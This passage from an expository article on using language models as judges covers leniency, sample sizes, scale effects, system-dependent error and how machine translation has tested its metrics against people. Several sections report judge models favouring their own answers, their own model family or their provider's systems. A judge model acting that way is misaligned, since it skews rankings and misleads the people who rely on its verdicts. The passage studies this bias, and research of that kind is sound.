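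Thakur and colleagues also fitted a simple model of leniency. In it, a judge assesses an answer accurately with some probability and marks the remaining answers correct at a fixed rate, whether or not they are. The first probability equals *s* − *f*. Their estimates for Mistral 7B, 0.70 for that probability and 0.87 for the fixed rate, imply a judged pass rate of about 0.26 + 0.70*p*. Such a judge passes about a quarter of wrong answers and scores a 60% system at 68%, but it still ranks systems in the correct order.

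Mistral 7B even ranked the models slightly better than the large Llama judges did, but this means little because, with nine systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation only from 1 to 0.98. The nine models also ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which made part of the ranking easy, but most judges had trouble ordering the weaker models. Not every weak judge had a steady bias. Gemma 2B, the judge that agreed least with people, scored some models higher than people did and others far lower.

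### What averaging removes, and what it costs

The formula describes pass rates over an unlimited number of answers. On a finite sample, a system's score also contains random error, which raises it on one set of questions and lowers it on another. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, but bias doesn't. A judge that passes 40% of bad answers does so whether it grades a hundred answers or a million. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), draws the same distinction. It adds that equal misclassification in both groups being compared usually makes an effect look smaller.

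Because the judge shrinks the gaps, random error can hide them more easily. Suppose we want to tell system C, which people pass 60% of the time, from system D, at 70%. The number of answers needed from each system is proportional to the sum of the two variances divided by the square of the gap:

- Error-free labels: (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² = 45
- The judge: (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² = 159

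An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 1,250 answers from each system with the judge, about 3.5 times the 350 required with error-free labels. With only 100 answers from each, D would score higher about 93% of the time with error-free labels and about 79% of the time with the judge. These figures assume that each system answers its own random sample of questions. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number of answers needed.

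For systems with similar pass rates, the multiplier is roughly one divided by the square of the item-level correlation between judge and people. In the example, the correlation was 0.53, which gives a multiplier of about 3.6. The 55% judge has a correlation of about 0.1 and would need more than 100 times as many answers as error-free labels would. As long as the error rates are constant, a judge with poor item-level agreement can still rank systems correctly, but it needs more answers to do so. This helps to explain how two of Han and Kim's judges could agree so poorly with voters on single battles and still nearly reproduce the voters' ranking.

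Medical researchers make the same calculation when software measures a trial's outcome. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial with 2,512 patients, in which a text classifier looks for discussions of patients' goals of care. With a perfect classifier, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity (the share of true negatives it correctly rejects) were both 80%, the smallest difference the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting would still be under 10 points.

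Sampling noise also complicates the choice between judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B is right on 90% of responses and A on 85%, but Collot and colleagues prefer A because it keeps 61% of the true gap between models, while B keeps only 49%. But A also flags more responses, so its rates vary more from sample to sample. By the calculation used for C and D, it would take almost the same number of responses under either judge to tell apart two models with violation rates near 8%, so A is hardly better than B for finding out which model is worse.

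Combining verdicts from repeated runs of the judge on the same answers removes a different part of the random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 13.6% of verdicts flip between runs at a high randomness setting, and estimates that combining eleven runs cuts the error to about 5%. It calls the flipped outcomes "incorrect", but a flip shows only that the judge is inconsistent.

Adding questions usually improves the ranking more than repeating the judge's runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines a ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot prompts. The limited number of prompts alone left five to seven of the nine pairs of adjacent models too close to separate, and the judge's run-to-run variation added at most one more pair.

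Neither kind of averaging reveals the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to separate the quality of responses from a judge's bias toward elaborate ones, using only the judge's comparisons. The comparisons determined the sum of the two but not how much each contributed, and collecting 26 times as many did not help. The bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones, so users have to test their judge for it.

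### A biased judge or a small human sample?

Human evaluation has random error too, and a small human sample can rank systems less accurately than a biased metric. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) opens with a case from the WMT translation contest. The first human evaluation ranked two systems in the opposite order from most metrics, but a second human evaluation matched the metrics.

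Wei and Jia explain this by treating people as unbiased but variable, and metrics as biased but stable. They took 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the 2016–2019 contests and 136 pairs of summarisation systems. They then resampled the data thousands of times to split each metric's disagreement with people into three parts. They define bias as the share of pairs that a metric would still put in the wrong order on an unlimited test set, so an offset shared by all systems does not count.

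| Metric and task | Pairs ordered differently from people | Due to bias | Due to the limited test set | Due to noise in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, translation | 10.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| BLEU, translation | 14.1% | 12.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| ROUGE, summarisation | 29.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% | −0.6% |

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, and BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's representations of their words. The negative figure arises because noisy human labels sometimes agree by chance with a metric that is wrong. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from bias, so scoring more outputs would hardly reduce it. On translation, a repeat of the human evaluation would have disagreed with the original on 6.5% of pairs.

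BERTScore was as good at picking the better translation system as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system. The contest collected more than 1,300 per system, so its full human evaluation was still better. A team that could collect only 200 would have done better with BERTScore. Wei and Jia estimate that detecting a one-point difference between two systems on the 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from annotators who always give each translation its correct score. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within three points of each other.

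All of this assumes the human judgments are unbiased. Many came from crowdworkers, who score translations differently from professional linguists. The 600 judgments are therefore equivalent to 600 from that pool of annotators rather than from experts.

### The assumption of constant error rates

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask when a judge's scores are enough to recover the true ranking without human labels. They start from the judge's confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers with each true score. They call it strong constancy when this table is the same for every system, and moderate constancy when it may differ for the judge's own answers, which allows for the judge favouring itself.

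For pass/fail scores, they prove that one judge is enough under strong constancy if it is more likely to pass good answers than bad ones. The proof is the subtraction shown earlier. The order is the same whatever the values of *s* and *f*, so nobody needs to know them.

Moderate constancy requires at least two judges and four systems. Suppose that models 1 and 2 are both judges and contestants, and that C and D are two other contestants with different pass rates. We ignore each judge's marks for itself, so only judge 2 marks model 1 and only judge 1 marks model 2. The two judges may be lenient to different degrees, so we can't compare those marks directly. But both judges also mark C and D, and for judge 2

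(*q*(1) − *q*(C)) / (*q*(D) − *q*(C)) = (*p*(1) − *p*(C)) / (*p*(D) − *p*(C))

because its *f* and its *s* − *f* cancel. The left side contains only judge 2's scores, and it gives the true position of model 1 relative to C and D. Judge 1's scores give the position of model 2 in the same way, so all four models can go on one scale.

The theorem applies only if its assumption holds, and real judges can violate that assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the judge's error rates on biology questions differed enough between two models that the raw scores ranked the weaker model higher.

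### Why three levels are different

In the earlier example with two answers per system, a judge put every answer in the right order but still ranked the systems incorrectly. This can happen with only three possible scores, even when the judge treats every system alike. Suppose that people mark answers 1, 2 or 3, and the judge converts these marks to 1, 1.2 and 3 with no random errors. One system always earns a 2 from people, and another earns a 1 on 60% of its answers and a 3 on the other 40%.

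| System | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: always 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Erratic: 1 on 60%, 3 on 40% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The judge ranks the erratic system above the steady one, which is the reverse of how people rank them. Scoring more answers would only make the wrong order look more certain.

The reversal comes from the middle score. If the judge gives 1s and 3s their proper scores but gives 2s an average of *a*, its average for a system is the true average plus (*a* − 2) times the system's share of 2s. The judged gap between two systems is therefore

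true gap + (*a* − 2) × (difference in their shares of 2s)

Here that is 0.2 + (−0.8 × 1), or −0.6. A much milder distortion would also have reversed the order, since any *a* below 1.8 is enough. But no value of *a* could reverse the order if both systems had the same share of 2s. The order would also be preserved if the judge's average scores for the three true marks were evenly spaced. On a graded scale, a judge that treats systems alike is guaranteed to rank every possible pair correctly only if equal steps in the human marks produce equal steps in its average scores. This is item-level agreement on gaps, up to a change of unit. Pass/fail scores always meet this condition because they have only one step.

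The human average arguably has the same weakness, because it treats a 2 as exactly halfway between a 1 and a 3. If a 2 is only slightly better than a 1, the erratic system may deserve its lead, and the judge has the better scale.

Economists have argued about this problem in surveys of happiness. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) argues that comparing averages on such a scale makes sense only if their order stays the same under every increasing transformation of the scale. The order stays the same when one group's share at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, a condition called stochastic dominance. The two systems here fail this test because the steady one has more answers marked at least 2 (100% against 40%), while the erratic one has more marked 3 (40% against none). If one system did dominate the other in the human marks, any judge that treated both systems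 alike and gave better answers higher scores on average would rank them in the same order. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) advises researchers to report routinely whether survey results hold under monotone transformations, and leaderboards built on five-point scores could report this too.

In practice, unlike in the example, we usually don't know how the judge distorts the scale, and Vossler and colleagues prove that we may not be able to infer it from the judge's scores. With three or more levels, the order of some systems remains undetermined even under strong constancy, with unlimited answers and any number of judges.

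Suppose a judge gives half of system X's answers a 1 and half a 2, and gives system Y a 1 on 70% of answers and a 3 on 30%. If the judge is perfect, Y is better, with a mean score of 1.6 to X's 1.5. But if the judge marks half of all true 2s down to 1 and gets everything else right, then all of X's answers deserve a 2, and X is better, with a mean of 2.0 to Y's 1.6. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and in both the judge treats the two systems alike. We need human marks, or some other knowledge of the judge, to tell which is correct.

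Vossler and colleagues present their theorems as a formal basis for the "folk wisdom" that language models judge better on two levels than on more. The theorems favour two levels, but switching to pass/fail also changes what is being measured. The steady system beats the erratic one by 100% to 40% if scores of 2 and above pass, but loses by 0% to 40% if only a 3 passes. A pass/fail judge could rank the systems correctly under either pass mark, but someone still has to choose the mark.

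### How robust are real rankings?

The theorem for three or more levels shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. To see how much real rankings depend on the assumptions, Vossler and colleagues tested five benchmarks: GPQA and MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), SummEval (news summaries) and MT-Bench (conversations). SummEval came with scores from older models. For the other four, the judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which the team chose because they were imperfect.

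They built a Bayesian model that starts from constant error rates and allows increasingly large departures from them. They also varied the assumed quality of the judges, but this hardly mattered, as the resulting rankings correlated above 0.99 with the original ones on every benchmark. Relaxing the assumption of constant error rates mattered on two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score levels | Correlation with original ranking after relaxing constancy | Simple average of judge scores: Spearman with true ranking | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian model |
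|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | above 0.95 | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.89 | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

The distance between systems' scores is probably a better guide to a leaderboard's reliability than the number of levels on the rating scale, which does not predict which rankings were fragile. MMLU Pro has two levels and was the most sensitive, though mainly when the assumed departures from constancy were very large. MT-Bench has five levels and was stable. Its systems ranged from Alpaca 13B to GPT-4, so only a severe distortion would reverse most pairs. On Omni-MATH, the systems had similar scores, and small changes in the assumed judge reordered them.

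Coverage is the share of systems whose true rank falls within a method's 95% interval, so it should be about 95%. The bootstrap, which resamples the questions, fell far short on most benchmarks because it accounts for random error but not for uncertainty about the judge. The Bayesian model came closer by giving wider intervals. It still reached only 74% on Omni-MATH, where the "true" ranking came from the language-model judges grading again with reference solutions.

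The Bayesian model improved the ranking itself much less. On GPQA the simple average had a slightly higher correlation than the model (0.922 versus 0.916), and on SummEval the two were almost equal, although Vossler and colleagues write that the model consistently achieves higher correlations.

They also tried prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of true labels to remove the judge's bias. With labels for 5% of the GPQA questions, the corrected ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.77 (with a wide interval of 0.45 to 0.89), compared with 0.92 for the uncorrected average. The most likely reason is that the correction removed a bias that had little effect on the order, and added random error from the few labelled questions. Wei and Jia gave the same reason for small human samples.

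## When does the judge's ranking depart from the human one?

In the four-system example, the judge passed 40% of every system's bad answers. Suppose system A writes so fluently that the judge passes 70% of its bad answers, and nothing else changes. Of 100 answers from A, the judge now passes 36 of the 40 good ones and 42 of the 60 bad ones, so A's pass rate rises from 60% to 78%. B, C and D still score 65%, 70% and 75%, so the judge now ranks the worst system first.

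This error is system-dependent, meaning that the judge's error rate, or the direction of its errors, differs from one system to another. When there are enough answers to rule out chance, system-dependent error is the main reason a judge's ranking departs from the human one. It has little effect on item-level statistics. In the example, percent agreement falls from 76.5% to 72% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.41, but Kendall's tau on the four systems falls from 1 to 0, because A now wins all three comparisons it should lose.

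A much smaller difference would also have changed the order. If the judge's false-positive rate for a system rises by *d*, the system's pass rate rises by *d* times its share of bad answers. A started five points behind B on the judge's scale, and 60% of its answers are bad, so A overtakes B if its false-positive rate rises by just over eight points. A judge that passes 49% of A's bad answers and 40% of B's ranks A above B, although people put B ten points ahead. A given rise helps weaker systems more because they have more bad answers. The same 30-point rise would add 18 points to A's score but 9 to D's.

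The ranking can also change when the judge marks correct answers as wrong. If D's correct answers were so terse that the judge passed only 75% of them, D would score 64.5% and drop from first to third.

### One curve per system

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) measured system-dependent error in translation directly in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, using data from the 2023 WMT contest. Experts had marked the errors in each translation and deducted points by severity, so a perfect translation scores 0 and worse ones score lower. For each translation system, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the average human score at each metric score. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell when the metric score rose. They also fitted one curve to the pooled data from all the systems.

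Ranking systems by their average metric score assumes that a given metric score corresponds to the same average human score for every system. This was far from true for XCOMET, the metric that correlated best with human scores in that year's contest. In Chinese–English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, which people rated best, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they rated worst.

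Von Däniken and colleagues measure a metric's error on a system by converting each of the system's metric scores to the human scale with the pooled curve, averaging the results and subtracting the system's actual human average. They call the difference the expected deviation, and it is positive if the metric overrates the system. SysDep, their measure for the whole metric, is the highest expected deviation among the systems minus the lowest. For XCOMET on Chinese–English, SysDep is 2.816.

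| System | Human average (rank of 15) | XCOMET average (rank) | Expected deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.1 (1st) | 0.889 (2nd) | −0.82 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.3 (2nd) | 0.893 (1st) | −0.49 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.8 (6th) | 0.856 (8th) | −0.03 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.4 (12th) | 0.820 (15th) | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.6 (15th) | 0.831 (12th) | +2.00 |

On the converted scale, two systems change places when the difference between their expected deviations favors the worse system and exceeds the true gap between them. People put Lan-BridgeMT about 0.2 points ahead of GPT-4, but XCOMET underrates it by 0.3 points relative to GPT-4, so the order reverses. ONLINE-A drops two places even though XCOMET rates it almost exactly right, because XCOMET overrates the two systems just below it. XCOMET reverses 10 of the 105 pairs of systems, which gives a tau of 0.81.

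Some of this could be sampling noise, so von Däniken and colleagues split the ratings of single systems into random halves and treated the halves as different systems. For XCOMET on Chinese–English, this produced a SysDep of at most 0.68, far below 2.8. On English–German, where they had fewer human ratings, noise alone could produce values as high as some of the real ones.

A metric with a high SysDep can still rank systems correctly. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, has a SysDep of 2.57 on English–German and ranks all twelve systems in the same order as humans do. XCOMET has an only slightly higher SysDep there, 2.83, but reverses 4 of the 66 system pairs.

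SysDep reflects differences in system quality as well as unequal treatment by the judge, because its curves map the judge's score to the human score, and that relationship depends on how good the system is. In the original four-system example, the judge treats all systems alike. Yet of the answers the judge passes, people pass 60% of A's and 84% of D's, only because A produces more bad answers. SysDep is 21.5 points in that example, although the ranking is perfect. It rises to 31.5 when A's bad answers become fluent. A judge that passes everything would have a SysDep of 30, the full distance between the best and worst systems.

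It therefore helps to compare SysDep with the range of the human averages. On Chinese–English, that range is about 4.5 points. XCOMET's SysDep is 63% of it, and GEMBA-MQM's SysDep of 1.58 is 35%. Splitting one system's ratings in half can't separate the two causes either, because both halves have the same quality.

The pattern of the deviations is better evidence. A metric that is merely poor at telling systems apart would usually overrate the worst system most. On English–German, people rated a system called AIRC far below all the others, and XCOMET overrated it by 0.57 points. But XCOMET overrated NLLB-Greedy by 1.14 points and the related NLLB-MBR-BLEU by 1.79, and it overrated both on the other two language pairs as well. It therefore probably scores these two systems differently from the others.

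### Equal slopes and equal intercepts

Psychometricians face the same problem when they use one questionnaire to compare groups of people. They model each answer as an intercept, plus a slope (called a loading) times the trait being measured, plus random error. Measurement invariance means that these parameters are the same in every group. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, which compares veterans with other patients, describes the usual sequence of tests, which check first that the slopes are equal (metric invariance) and then that the intercepts are equal too (scalar invariance). If the intercepts differ, people with the same level of the trait get different average scores depending on their group.

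Equal slopes are enough to compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group, but comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of strain at work, takes this condition from the psychometrician William Meredith. A leaderboard compares group averages, with systems as the groups, so it requires both.

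For a pass/fail judge, the earlier formula *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p* has the same form, with the false-positive rate *f* as the intercept and *s* − *f* as the slope. Constant error rates, which the constancy theorems assume, are therefore a case of measurement invariance. When A's bad answers become fluent, the intercept for A rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Correlations computed within each system can't detect a difference in intercepts between systems. Suppose a judge gives every answer from system X two marks more than people do, and every answer from system Y exactly the human mark. Within each system, the judge's marks correlate perfectly with the human ones. But if people give X an average of 6 and Y an average of 7, the judge gives X an average of 8 and ranks it above Y. Validating a judge on one model's outputs therefore doesn't show whether it can compare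 that model with another.

### Rankings built from the human labels

The most striking case comes from search engine research, in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025). The paper used two public collections of search queries, for which human assessors had labelled the relevance of passages on a four-point scale. A keyword search (BM25) found 100 passages for each query, and different rankers then put them in order. Seven of the rankers used language models, and the team built six more, called "oracles", from the human labels. One oracle sorted the passages perfectly by label, and the other five used the same order but swapped one or two top passages with bottom ones.

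They scored each ranker with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. They calculated it once with the human labels and again with labels from each of four Gemini models. The smallest model's labels were useless. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 2019 collection.

| Ranker | Score with human labels | Score with the judge's labels |
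|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Strongest language-model ranker | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Oracle with two swaps at the top | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The judge put all seven language-model rankers above the perfect oracle. Its tau with the human ranking was 0.08 over all fourteen systems, but 0.60 among the oracles alone. In the published scores, the judge reversed the human order in only 5 of 36 pairs within the two groups, but in 37 of the 42 pairs that matched a language-model ranker with an oracle. A difference in intercepts would produce this pattern, with a usable order within each group and a large error between them.

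Balog and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are biased toward language-model rankers. This is plausible because both estimate how relevant a passage is to a query and may make the same mistakes. But the design exaggerates the bias, because the oracles rank with the same human labels used to score them and so benefit from every mistake and borderline decision in those labels. Another human assessor would also have given the perfect oracle less than 0.89. Without a second set of human labels, we can't tell how much of the drop in its score is due to the judge.

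The judge's preference did not extend to machine-written text. After Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, the scores Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the perfect oracle differed by less than 0.02 on each collection, which was not a significant change. The error seems to come from how the rankers choose passages rather than from the passages' style.

### Judges that favour stronger models

Errors that depend on which system is being judged can also leave the ranking intact. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had language models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems, which have checkable solutions. On problems that only one of the two answering models had solved, the judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker one was.

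A judge with these errors scores weak models too low and strong ones too high, so it exaggerates the gaps between them. It still identifies the better model, as Stephan and colleagues found. They suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70 to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of style. But problems that a weak model solves and a strong one doesn't are unusual, and they may mislead the judge as well as the strong model. The judge could then make the same errors without being influenced by style.

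Formatting is a clearer example of style affecting verdicts. Soumik (2026), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. If only one of two systems uses markdown, most of these judges would favor it more than people would.

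### Judges that favour their relatives

Many studies have found that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. In September 2026, Arena reported that judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. *Preference Leakage* (2026) found that judges also favour models trained on synthetic data from a model related to the judge.

A judge's preference for answers from its own model family is hard to measure, because those answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same four families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers. The obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this can be misleading. It made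 the Qwen judge look heavily biased (by 16 points) and the Yi judge unbiased. However, Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families the measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality.

Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
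|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased toward models from their own families. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. The judges assigned tokens in text from their own family about twice the probability of tokens in text from another family, and including this probability in the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. As Awuni and colleagues say, this association does not show that familiarity causes the preference.

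The average difference was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the leaderboard compares every model with a fixed opponent rather than with each of the other families in turn.

Other evidence suggests that self-preference varies a great deal. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-examined earlier findings of self-preference with a better baseline, and only 51% remained statistically significant. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), a small study of judges that scored stories, found only a slight preference for the judge's own model family. Using a more capable judge is not a dependable remedy, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias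 of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the stronger ones were not reliably less biased.

### A preregistered test

By 2026, researchers often repeated that judges can disagree with people on many individual items and still rank systems well. On this basis, Han and Kim predicted, before collecting their results on the 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, that the median kappa across judges would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

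Han and Kim chose the nine systems mainly by how many battles each had been in. The judges compared every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. Han and Kim counted a win only if the judge picked the same system both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

The prediction was right about kappa, which had a median of 0.22, but wrong about tau, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 with a median of 0.67. A tau of 0.67 means that 6 of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order.

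| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Clear verdicts on pairs of systems that match the voters' | Preference for its own provider's systems, in points | Preference for Anthropic's systems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | +19 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | −14 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | +13 | +7 |
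| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | +17 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | −4 | +25 |

The fourth column covers the 23 pairs of systems between which voters had a statistically clear preference. A judge gave fewer than 23 clear verdicts when some of its own results were too close to call. The last two columns show how much more a judge favoured a provider's systems than the voters did, with the fifth column measuring this relative to how the judge treated the other providers.

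Flash-Lite had the strongest preference for its own provider, yet it was one of the two best judges at ranking. This is probably because voters had already placed Google's two systems first and fourth, so extra support for them changed the ranking little. Anthropic's three systems were the bottom three, so favouring them changed the ranking much more. The more a judge favoured them, the lower its tau generally was. The Opus and Sonnet judges moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but a very strong one for Anthropic's, and its ranking barely agreed with the human one. Five judges are too few to establish a rule, and both columns come from the same verdicts, but the pattern suggests that excluding a judge's own provider is not enough to keep its ranking close to the human one.

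The judges' preferences by provider also show that at least some of their errors were systematic. Tau can't show this with only nine systems, because it can't distinguish a biased judge from a noisy one. Han and Kim calculated what tau each judge would get if its disagreements with voters fell at random, and every observed tau was within the expected range.

More verdicts would not have solved the problem. On 22 of the 23 pairs tested, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference with 25 verdicts. Eight of those pairs required 50 or more human votes, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reproduce the preference reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with the largest samples available.

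### What agreement between judges showed

Someone without human labels can check a judge against a second judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap models. On average, a clear verdict from one judge matched the voters' verdict 80% of the time, and a verdict that two judges shared matched it 90% of the time.

The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. When Luna agreed with Haiku or Flash-Lite, the shared verdict was right on 7 of 8 pairs, but this left the other 15 of the 23 comparisons without a verdict. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were right on 22, so combining them was no more accurate than using either alone. A vote among all five judges reached a tau of 0.78, worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

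Disagreement with a second judge is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a judge is right. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for an answer's position. Han and Kim report that in Arena's study of twelve judges, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges picked the same response.

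That figure sounds worse for the judges than it is, because each battle has only one vote. Suppose 75% of people would prefer response X in every battle. A judge that always picks X would match the majority every time but the single vote only 75% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.5. Three such judges would all disagree with the voter in 25% of battles. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with the voter in fewer than 2% of battles.

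Han and Kim found a similar excess. Their three cheap judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each had a preference, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim had predicted this, but they don't call it shared bias, because one vote per battle isn't enough to distinguish bias from an unusual voter. Voter noise probably explains much of the excess, since the three judges shared only one wrong verdict on the 23 pairs of systems, where individual voters' quirks average out. Collecting several votes on each of even a few hundred battles would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

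### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier studies were more encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, and Thakur and colleagues found that even weak judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. The JuStRank benchmark showed that a judge can be better at judging individual responses than at ranking systems, or the reverse.

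Part of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic, since Spearman's correlation is usually higher than tau for the same ranking. Haiku and Flash-Lite had a tau of 0.89 but a Spearman correlation of 0.97, about the same as Thakur's judges. Opus and Sonnet had 0.78 and Luna 0.22, so the judges differ on either scale. The agreement figures for single verdicts aren't directly comparable either, because Zheng's team treated ties differently from Han and Kim.

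Han and Kim's systems were also harder to separate than Thakur's, which differed widely in ability. All nine were popular commercial or large open models from 2025. Balog and colleagues warn that adding systems of widely different quality raises a rank correlation even if the judge can't order the best ones. When systems are close in quality, a modest error that varies by system can reverse their order.

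Agreement also depends on what the human judgments are based on. Trivia answers are right or wrong, and Thakur's markers almost always agreed. Arena voters choose whichever response they like, and Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do. This could explain why Opus and Sonnet did worse than the cheaper Haiku, but nobody has tested it on these battles. If it is true, the rankings differ partly because judges and voters use different criteria, and a low tau would not show which ranking is better.

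Luna may also have been an unfair choice. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, and they can't say whether its poor results come from the model or the setting. They also dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons, after seeing some of the results. The prediction required a median tau above 0.8, which allows at most three reversals among the 36 pairs. Leaving out Luna raises the median to 0.78, so the prediction still fails, but narrowly instead of clearly.

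Noisy human votes might explain the median number of reversed pairs, but they are a weaker explanation for the range of 2 to 15 across judges, because all five were tested on the same battles, with the same prompt and against the same votes. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find which judge suits the task. For a ranking, those labels need to cover several of the systems being compared, because labels for only one can't show whether the judge treats the others differently.

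## How has machine translation tested its metrics against people?

Machine translation researchers have compared their metrics' scores with human judgments every year since 2007, in a task attached to the WMT contest. The organisers have changed the test several times, usually because someone found that a metric could do well on it without rating translations accurately.

The set-up has changed little. Competing systems translate the same texts, people score the translations, and research teams submit metrics that score them. The organisers then measure agreement on single segments and on whole systems. The method of human scoring has changed more. Annotators ranked translations until 2015 and then rated them on a slider from 0 to 100. From 2020 the metrics task also used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an expert highlights every error and labels its type and severity. Each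 minor error generally deducts one point and each major error five, so the expert never picks an overall score.

In 2025, 14 of the 16 language pairs used a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight the errors without naming their type, then rate the translation on a slider where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect.

### What one bad system does to a correlation

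In its early years the task compared system scores using Spearman's correlation. Many systems were almost equally good, and swapping them greatly lowered a metric's correlation. In 2014 the organisers therefore switched to Pearson's correlation, which is barely affected by such swaps but is very sensitive to outliers.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated the 2019 results without the outlying systems. They measured each system's distance from the median human score and dropped it if that distance exceeded 2.5 times a robust estimate of the spread. (The ordinary standard deviation would not do, because the outliers themselves inflate it.)

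| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
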